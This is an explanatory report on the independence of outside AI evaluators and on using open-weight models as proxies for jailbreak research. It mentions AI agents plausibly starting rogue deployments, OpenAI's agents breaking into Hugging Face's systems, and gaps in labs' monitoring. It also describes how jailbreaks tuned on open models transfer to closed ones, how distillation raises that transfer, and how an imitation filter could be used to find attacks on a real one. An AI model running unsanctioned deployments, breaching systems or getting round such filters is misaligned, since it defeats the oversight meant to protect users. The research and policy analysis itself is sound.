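The clearest evidence of this pressure in AI comes from an evaluator's own account. METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as smaller decisions. Its example was a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company drop out without METR announcing it. If so, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

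### Who sets the questions

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. Facebook (2020) said the researchers would record their hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly. When the first papers appeared, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* pointed out that the word "independent" appears 18 times in Meta's press release.

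Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it had "independence by permission from Meta", and he didn't recommend the project as a model. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

The academics had the final say over research design, analysis and the framing of the papers. But Meta could refuse a study on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let them invent new features to test. For example, they could pay people to leave Facebook or switch a feed to chronological order, but they couldn't build a different feed to see whether it reduced polarization. So if they found that an existing option made little difference, they still couldn't tell whether a better design would have helped.

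The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer information.

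Meta's researchers also recommended that, of the 17 planned papers, the experiments be finished first. They had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. Many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization. Wagner also saw an innocent explanation for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Other results took much longer. A working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) came out in May 2025, four and a half years after the election.

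AI developers also set the scope of the work they allow. OpenAI, for example, chose the training run that METR may examine. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether a different run would have been more revealing.

The same thing could happen to our researcher even if nobody changed her draft. Suppose the developer lets her test its biology filter only in English, where it catches 98 of 100 dangerous questions. She could publish an accurate and favourable paper even if the filter failed nearly half the time in another language. If she asked to test other languages, she should at least say so.

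### Money and credits

Medicine has the best measurements of how results differ when a company pays for the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

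Lundh and colleagues calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of industry-sponsored studies favouring the product / share of other studies favouring it

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would favour it in their results, and about 67 in their conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

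The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most checks and better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The bias may come from choices these checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with, or whether to publish at all.

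Sponsored studies don't always report more favourable results. In animal research on cholesterol-lowering statins, industry-sponsored studies were less likely to report favourable results, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The ratio was 0.74, but the interval ran from 0.44 to 1.23, so there may have been no real difference.

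These ratios don't apply directly to AI. Drug companies often carry out the trials themselves, and nobody has assembled a large set of sponsored and unsponsored evaluations of the same AI models. But the medical research does show that a literature can be biased even when the methods of each study are sound.

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it but accepts free tokens. But Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to develop into a normal industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

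Apollo's rules remove the most obvious incentive to please a client, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract. METR has a similar reason to want the next batch of tokens. Either could plausibly soften a report, but no public evidence shows that either has.

### The hope of a job

There is even less evidence that job prospects affect evaluators' independence. Some evaluators have gone on to work for developers, as have some of Anthropic's past fellows. Mikita Balesni, who helped found Apollo, and Jasmine Wang, who led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, both later joined OpenAI. An evaluator can therefore reasonably hope for such a job, but that doesn't show that the hope has changed anyone's findings.

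Evaluators hired by a company can also bring their habits with them. At OpenAI, Balesni kept working closely with outside safety groups, and he says he lost his job because of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

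KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes accounts from Korbak, Balesni and Wang of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email.

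In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees dated October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. They also said Wang had once needed access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to end her access, but IT had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter. All three denied leaking information for a news article about how hard it had become to monitor OpenAI's newest models.

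Korbak wrote on X that he believed the real reason for his dismissal was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it doesn't dismiss people for doing so. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It hasn't published specifics. METR declined to comment.

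The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI could have made the same statement whether its investigation was honest or a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz sympathized with the three researchers but acknowledged that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal.

The dismissals may have the same effect on outside research whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. The former employees wrote that their colleagues had become afraid to speak, and some people who had left OpenAI earlier agreed that the dismissals would deter dissent. Mowshowitz noted that current staff had said nothing publicly, which could be due to fear or to ordinary discretion about a personnel matter.

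In 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers for alleged leaks, and Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to be free to criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In an open letter that same year, current and former OpenAI employees complained that the industry lacked whistleblower protections, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive*.

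OpenAI has not so far used the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, which was one of the three employees' fears. In November it announced new assessments by both METR and Apollo. Those assessments are narrower than Altman had promised, and nobody outside the company knows whether staff speak as freely to the assessors as they would have in August.

### Unfavourable findings

Dependence doesn't silence evaluators completely, since METR has published a good deal that embarrasses developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes its study of four companies, concluded that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without people knowing.

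In March 2026 METR reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, according to METR's *Updates*. The same month, it said it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main safety claims for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't reduce METR's access in response, and seven months later it gave six METR researchers desks and laptops. On October 22, three weeks after news of the dismissals broke, METR and Redwood published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

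The academics who worked with Meta also objected to the company releasing a statement about the studies before the papers, and Meta waited. In the statement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence against the idea that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science* disputed his interpretation. *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that Wagner found Meta mostly kept its promises.

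Dependence on permission clearly doesn't prevent criticism, but it is harder to judge how much it weakens criticism, because readers can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out. METR disclosed that its report on the four companies omitted some details supporting its main claims and did not mark every omission in the text.

The published criticisms were also fairly easy for the companies to accept. A developer benefits from learning about a gap in its monitoring that it can fix, and METR's finding about rogue deployments applied to the companies as a group. Independence would face a harder test if an evaluator with privileged access concluded that one developer should cancel a profitable release.

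### What the remedies would fix

Most proposed remedies deal with money, which is the easiest dependence to remove.

| Remedy | Loss of access | Developer's control of scope | Money and credits | Hope of renewal or a job | Staff fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside funding | No effect | No effect | Removes most of it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Refusing payment | No effect | No effect | Credits may remain | Reduces it | No effect |
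| Registering methods in advance | No effect | Exposes changes | No effect | Makes softening harder | No effect |
| Several evaluators | Limits the damage | Helps if they choose different questions | No effect | Could make it worse | No effect |
| Pooled funds | No effect | No effect | Separates payer from evaluator | Reduces it | No effect |
| Written rules on contact with outsiders | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

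METR is the strongest example of an organization with outside funding. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing center. METR says its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. With that much money, METR could refuse a developer's terms and still pay its staff.

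METR could probably also pay for its use of public models. A thief who stole its key in March used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, a rate of around $10 million a year. But METR can't buy access to models that aren't for sale, or permission to read a company's monitoring records.

Evidence from medicine gives some support to funding research from more than one source. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those it co-funded. Shared funding may not have caused the difference, because companies may fully fund trials of the products they trust most.

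Researchers who refuse a company's money can get less access to its data. The academics on the Facebook project took no money from the company, and one of their leaders, Joshua Tucker, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Other academics get raw data from platforms by becoming temporary employees, but Tucker's group had ruled this out, so its members had to watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They also needed universities rich enough to pay for research assistants and a publicity firm, which many researchers elsewhere couldn't afford.

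Registering methods in advance makes it harder to soften a study after seeing the results. Our researcher could publish her languages, number of attempts and grading rule before she tested the filter. If the final paper covered fewer languages, readers would ask why. The METR employee on the forum thought that METR could demand the right to register methods in advance if it mattered, and said that METR leaves many of its options unused and doesn't ask for others it could get. Open-ended work, such as a search for an unknown jailbreak, is harder to register, though she could still specify how many attempts she would make and what would count as success.

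Registering a study plan in advance doesn't oblige a developer to allow the right experiment. The Facebook researchers registered their hypotheses, but Meta still decided which changes to the platform they could test. The study of highly cited trials also found no clear benefit from openness about methods. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full public protocol and 84% of those without. However, only 50 of the 409 trials lacked a full public protocol, and a protocol published with the results isn't the same as one registered beforehand.

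Having several evaluators helps most when they examine the same question separately. If each had a 30% chance of playing down a serious problem, the chance that three would all do so is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or about 3%. That calculation assumes that they decide independently, and three organizations that all need OpenAI's permission may feel the same pressure. OpenAI's four assessors also have different tasks, so they would rarely catch one another's omissions. A larger number could even increase the pressure, because a developer with ten willing evaluators can more easily do without the most critical one.

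Pooled funds put a third party between funders and evaluators. METR receives some of its money this way, through philanthropic funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Developers could also pay into a common fund that someone else distributed, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose its next fee over a harsh report. But a developer could still deny that evaluator access. Pooling also makes it harder for readers to find out who funded a study.

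None of these remedies would help an employee who is afraid to talk to an evaluator. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about the dismissals. The rules might cover which documents an employee can share, who has to approve the rest, and what happens after an honest mistake. Employees would still need to see the company follow the rules.

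Evaluators' need for a developer's permission is the hardest form of dependence to remove. A safe harbor would limit the developer's power to ban researchers' accounts, and a law could require it to admit researchers it would rather exclude. Without either, even an evaluator with $71 million, a registered plan and no wish to work in industry needs the developer to approve its next study.

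## Open-weight models as a substitute for privileged access

Researchers don't need a developer's approval to study an open-weight model. They can download it, attack it, retrain it and publish whatever they find, and no company can end their access halfway through. If they can't get permission to examine a closed model, they can examine an open one as a proxy, which gives them full white-box access but to a different model from the one they want to understand.

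### How the method works

A researcher without privileged access to a closed model first chooses an open-weight model that resembles it as closely as possible. She studies or attacks the open model with any tools, including gradients and fine-tuning. Then she tries her best results on the closed model through its public API and counts how often they work.

*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) describes this as common practice for jailbreaks and recommends proxies that are likely to share the target's weaknesses, such as open models from the same family. Some closed models have open relatives. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google publishes Gemma alongside its closed Gemini models. But Epoch AI lists Claude models as available only through an API, so if our researcher's biology filter protects Claude, she must use another company's model as her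 proxy.

The final check is still an attack on the closed model, so it can get her account suspended. But it needs far fewer queries than a search from scratch, because she has done the searching on her own machines.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used gradients on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families to search for strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then tested the strings on closed models with 388 requests.

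| Closed model | Success with the plain request | Success with at least one attack string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

With four strings and 388 requests, the whole test took at most 1,552 attempts on most of the models. At 1.4 cents an attempt, that would cost about $22.

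The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the team checked eight replies from PaLM 2 for each attempt, which gave that model more chances to fail. Zou and colleagues also warned against taking the table's apparent trend as evidence that newer models resist attacks better. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, while none of the proxies was a copy of Claude in this way. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies.

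Claude's chat website also seemed to have a filter that rejected some requests before they reached the model, while its API did not. The same attack on the same model could therefore fail on the website but work through the API.

The attack strings' success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, probably because the later strings exploited quirks of the open models. A researcher who kept only the string that worked best on the open models could miss one that worked better on a closed model.

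### Lower rates on newer models

Attacks of this kind have worked much less often on newer closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tuned a string on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), a version of the 2023 attack worked on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1 and none of those to GPT-5.

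*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied a related threat, instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The researchers tuned attacks on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks still worked more than 20% of the time on Qwen models with 235 billion parameters (weights), about 59 times as many as Qwen3-4B has. They worked up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this experiment, an attack's success on other models depended far more on shared model family than on similar size.

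Low rates could mean that closed models have become more robust, or only that they have less in common with the proxies. They could also reflect filters, since OpenAI screens requests to GPT-5 by risk. An API test can't easily distinguish these explanations.

The GPT-5 result also shows why a failed transfer is weak evidence of safety. Seven established methods scored zero on GPT-5, but the strongest new method in the same study reached 18.67%, so a researcher with only the older methods would have reported no failures.

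A better choice of proxies can raise the success rate. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), adding proxies that split text into tokens differently raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks often transferred from stronger open models to smaller ones, but not necessarily from weaker open models to larger ones. The studies above mostly used small proxies, so the low success rates they reported may understate what someone with a large proxy could achieve.

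Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers grade replies differently. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging a reply by its opening words consistently overstated success, compared with having another model judge its meaning.

### Why some attacks carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models share weaknesses. They tried 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests with 20 open models, which gave them 380 pairs of models to compare. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and used the models' activations to find each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity score was

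neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

When two models had higher similarity scores, a jailbreak's strength on one better predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is encouraging for applying results from open models to much larger closed ones.

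The researchers then used distillation to make some proxies more similar to their targets, training each proxy to imitate its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks developed on the distilled proxy transferred better, although the proxy had not been trained on the target's answers to harmful requests.

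All the targets in this study were open models. Our researcher couldn't calculate the similarity score for a closed model, because she would need the target's activations. She could still try distillation. At 1.4 cents each, 52,000 replies would cost about $730, which a $1,000 credit award would cover. But she would have to check the developer's terms first, since OpenAI's 2024 early access terms banned training other models on its outputs.

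*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers an explanation for why an attack that works on one model can fail on another. A successful attack shifts the first model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent, but another model may weigh those words differently. In one example, one of the request's key words had a weight of 21% in the first model and 31% in the second. The attack then fails to shift the second model's focus, and that model detects the harmful request.

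### Mechanisms and defences

A finding about how models work is more likely to apply to a closed model if it holds in several unrelated open ones. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found that a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusals in several open models, according to Angell, Brinkmann and He. Removing it stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests.

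Closed models trained in similar ways probably refuse by an at least partly similar mechanism, but outsiders can't look inside them for the refusal direction. They can only test for the behaviour it predicts, which other mechanisms might also produce. The same lack of access meant that only OpenAI's staff could look inside GPT-4o for the cause of its misbehaviour after training on insecure code.

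Results about defences depend heavily on which model is used as the proxy. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that carry over between models, reports that a direct white-box attack succeeded 5% of the time on an undefended Llama-3-8B and 77% of the time on an undefended Mistral model. A new defence tested only on Llama would have little room to show an improvement, and testing only on Mistral might overestimate how much the defence would help a model with good safety training.

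A weak proxy can also mislead researchers about how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. A researcher who generalized from the smaller model would overestimate how much jailbreaks degrade the stronger model's answers. All four authors work at Anthropic, and the finding is probably more credible because it is awkward for their employer.

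The transfer of jailbreaks between models can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak written for a 70-billion-parameter model that also worked on one with 125 million. If that happens often enough, a developer could run each request through small models first and check their replies for unsafe content before passing the request to the main model. A university lab could develop most of such a defence on open models, but only the developer could measure how many harmless requests it would block in real traffic.

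### Filters and account monitoring

None of these experiments shows how a private safeguard classifier works. Our researcher could build an imitation of the biology filter, because Anthropic has published the general method behind it. With the imitation's weights, she could use gradients to find attacks that work on it, then try them on the real filter.

But she doesn't know the real filter's full rules, training examples or threshold. Anthropic's newer design also uses the main model's activations, so she couldn't fully imitate it without Claude itself. She might find a general weakness in filters of this kind, but she couldn't say how close an attack had come to getting past Anthropic's.

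Account monitoring is even harder to imitate with an open model running on a researcher's own machine. The number of attempts an attacker gets before losing an account depends on the developer's rules, its staff and other customers' traffic, and the researcher's setup has none of these.

### How far open models lag behind

An open model is a better proxy for a closed one when their capabilities are similar, so the gap between the best open and closed models matters. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which combines many tests of ability. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was around three months.

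The gap in hacking ability seems larger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

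In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The gap hasn't necessarily widened, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. AISI also cautions that its results don't cover other abilities, so they don't show how well an open model could replace a closed one on biology.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. The essay also notes that private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the model.

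Capability scores also don't measure the effects of safety training. The open models AISI tested rarely refused requests, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request a few times. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped develop software exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A jailbreak that works on one of these models may therefore fail against a closed model with stricter safety training. A researcher may have to choose between a highly capable proxy that rarely refuses and a weaker one with better safeguards, such as Llama-3-8B.

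### The hardware

Memory is the main obstacle to using a large proxy. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. An H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

1,050 / 80 = 13.1

and the weights alone need at least 14 processors. The computer needs further memory for the text it is working on, and more again to calculate gradients. At 16 bits per weight, the memory for the weights doubles. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists open models on either side of this size.

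| Model | Weights | Processors at 8 bits | Processors at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small proxy | 14 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 5 | 10 |
| Example in the text | 1.05 trillion | 14 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 20 | 40 |

Many of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, for instance, uses 32 billion out of about a trillion. This makes these models faster but barely reduces the memory they need, because the next token may use different weights.

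Cloud companies usually rent out these processors in machines of eight, so our researcher would need two machines for the 8-bit version. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs?* advertises H100s at $2 an hour each. Sixteen would cost $32 an hour, so $1,000 would last about 31 hours. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would let her use one machine for twice as long. But compression changes the model slightly, so she should check whether its refusals have changed.

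Retraining every weight takes far more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, so the example model would need 16.8 terabytes, or 210 processors. Researchers can avoid most of this by compressing the original weights, leaving them fixed and training a small number of extra ones. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this technique on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes test prompts. It also used a model of that size as the proxy in its transfer tests, which were part of a study of 46 models from 13 families.

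A researcher who needs only text output can pay a hosting company per token instead of arranging her own hardware. AISI estimated that one long hacking test would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Large samples are therefore much cheaper, but a text service gives her no more access to the model's internals than a closed API would.

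Hardware costs are difficult to budget for. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found little information about the hardware used to train and run them.

### Shared machines

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers work on the internals of large open models without renting hardware. Northeastern University developed it with a publicly funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains.

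*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can run experiments on a remotely hosted model. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change, and at what point. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs them on a copy of the model that is already loaded and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy, so nobody has to pay for 16 processors that sit idle between experiments. Researchers can work with activations, gradients and weights, which would cover most of the white-box experiments that developers of closed models don't allow.

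NDIF gives researchers free access to models and lists various sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among them. These are well behind the best open models. Epoch AI gives the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 a score of 142, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6 and 158 for GPT-5.5. A researcher who relies on R1 therefore faces about twice the usual gap between open models and the frontier. That may not matter much for a study of how refusals work, but it could change the result of a study of whether a jailbroken model gives useful biology advice.

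To run a newer model, she could apply for time on a public supercomputer, apply through the National AI Research Resource pilot, or rent machines with a grant. In each case she would need to set up the model herself, which could easily use up a two-week allocation.

### What proxies can and can't settle

How useful an open-weight model is as a proxy for a closed one depends on whether the researcher is studying a method, a particular closed model, or the whole system around that model.

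| Question | What a proxy can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this open model easy to misuse? | Settle it | The researcher is testing the real system |
| Can fine-tuning undo a given type of safety training? | Settle it for the models tested | She can apply the training and then try to reverse it |
| Does a cheaper way of measuring rare failures work? | Settle it for the models tested | She can compare it with very large samples |
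| Does a closed model have the same weakness? | Suggest it | A successful API test would confirm it; a failed one wouldn't rule it out |
| How do refusals work inside a closed model? | Suggest it | She can't inspect the closed model's activations |
| How useful is a jailbroken answer? | Suggest it | Weaker models may lose more ability |
| How narrowly did a private filter stop an attack? | Nothing | She needs the filter's scores |
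| How soon would a developer catch an attacker? | Nothing | She needs the monitoring records |
| Does a particular closed model contain a backdoor? | Nothing | Another model won't have the same one |

Proxies are therefore most useful for research on methods, such as Che and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with other attacks, which needed no developer's permission. They are least useful for judging whether one company's safeguards work, which is what our researcher set out to do. She could still use an open model to develop attacks and decide which are worth trying. She would then need an exemption and the filter's scores for far fewer queries, a request that a developer might be more willing to grant.

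### If open releases stop or fall behind

Researchers who use open-weight models as proxies don't need a closed developer's permission, but they need other companies to keep publishing model weights. Epoch AI's records show that some companies already withhold the weights of certain models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark only through an API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, although it has published the weights of many other Qwen models. The strongest open models in the records mostly come from a few Chinese companies, so a policy change in China could greatly reduce the supply.

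There are serious reasons to restrict releases. AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that refusal training is often easy to remove. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Defenders of openness reply that the same models help people protect themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

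Efforts to stop distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, could also make open models less useful as proxies. The Decoder suggests distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 trails the leading US models on cyber tasks. If open developers do train on closed models' answers, their models probably share more of the closed models' weaknesses, as Vicuna seems to have shared GPT-3.5's. Preventing this copying would still protect a closed developer's business, and perhaps its users.

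Researchers could keep using the copies they already have. AISI counts this permanence as a benefit of open models, since no provider can change or retire them and others can repeat an experiment years later. Old copies would still be good for testing methods, but researchers would probably learn less from them about each new closed model.

Closed developers could reduce this problem by releasing small models that have the same safety training as their main products but lack their most dangerous abilities. Such a model couldn't show how much harm a jailbreak of the full-sized one would do, and attacks found on it might not work on a much larger model. But it would give jailbreak researchers a close proxy for their target, which those who study Claude don't have now.
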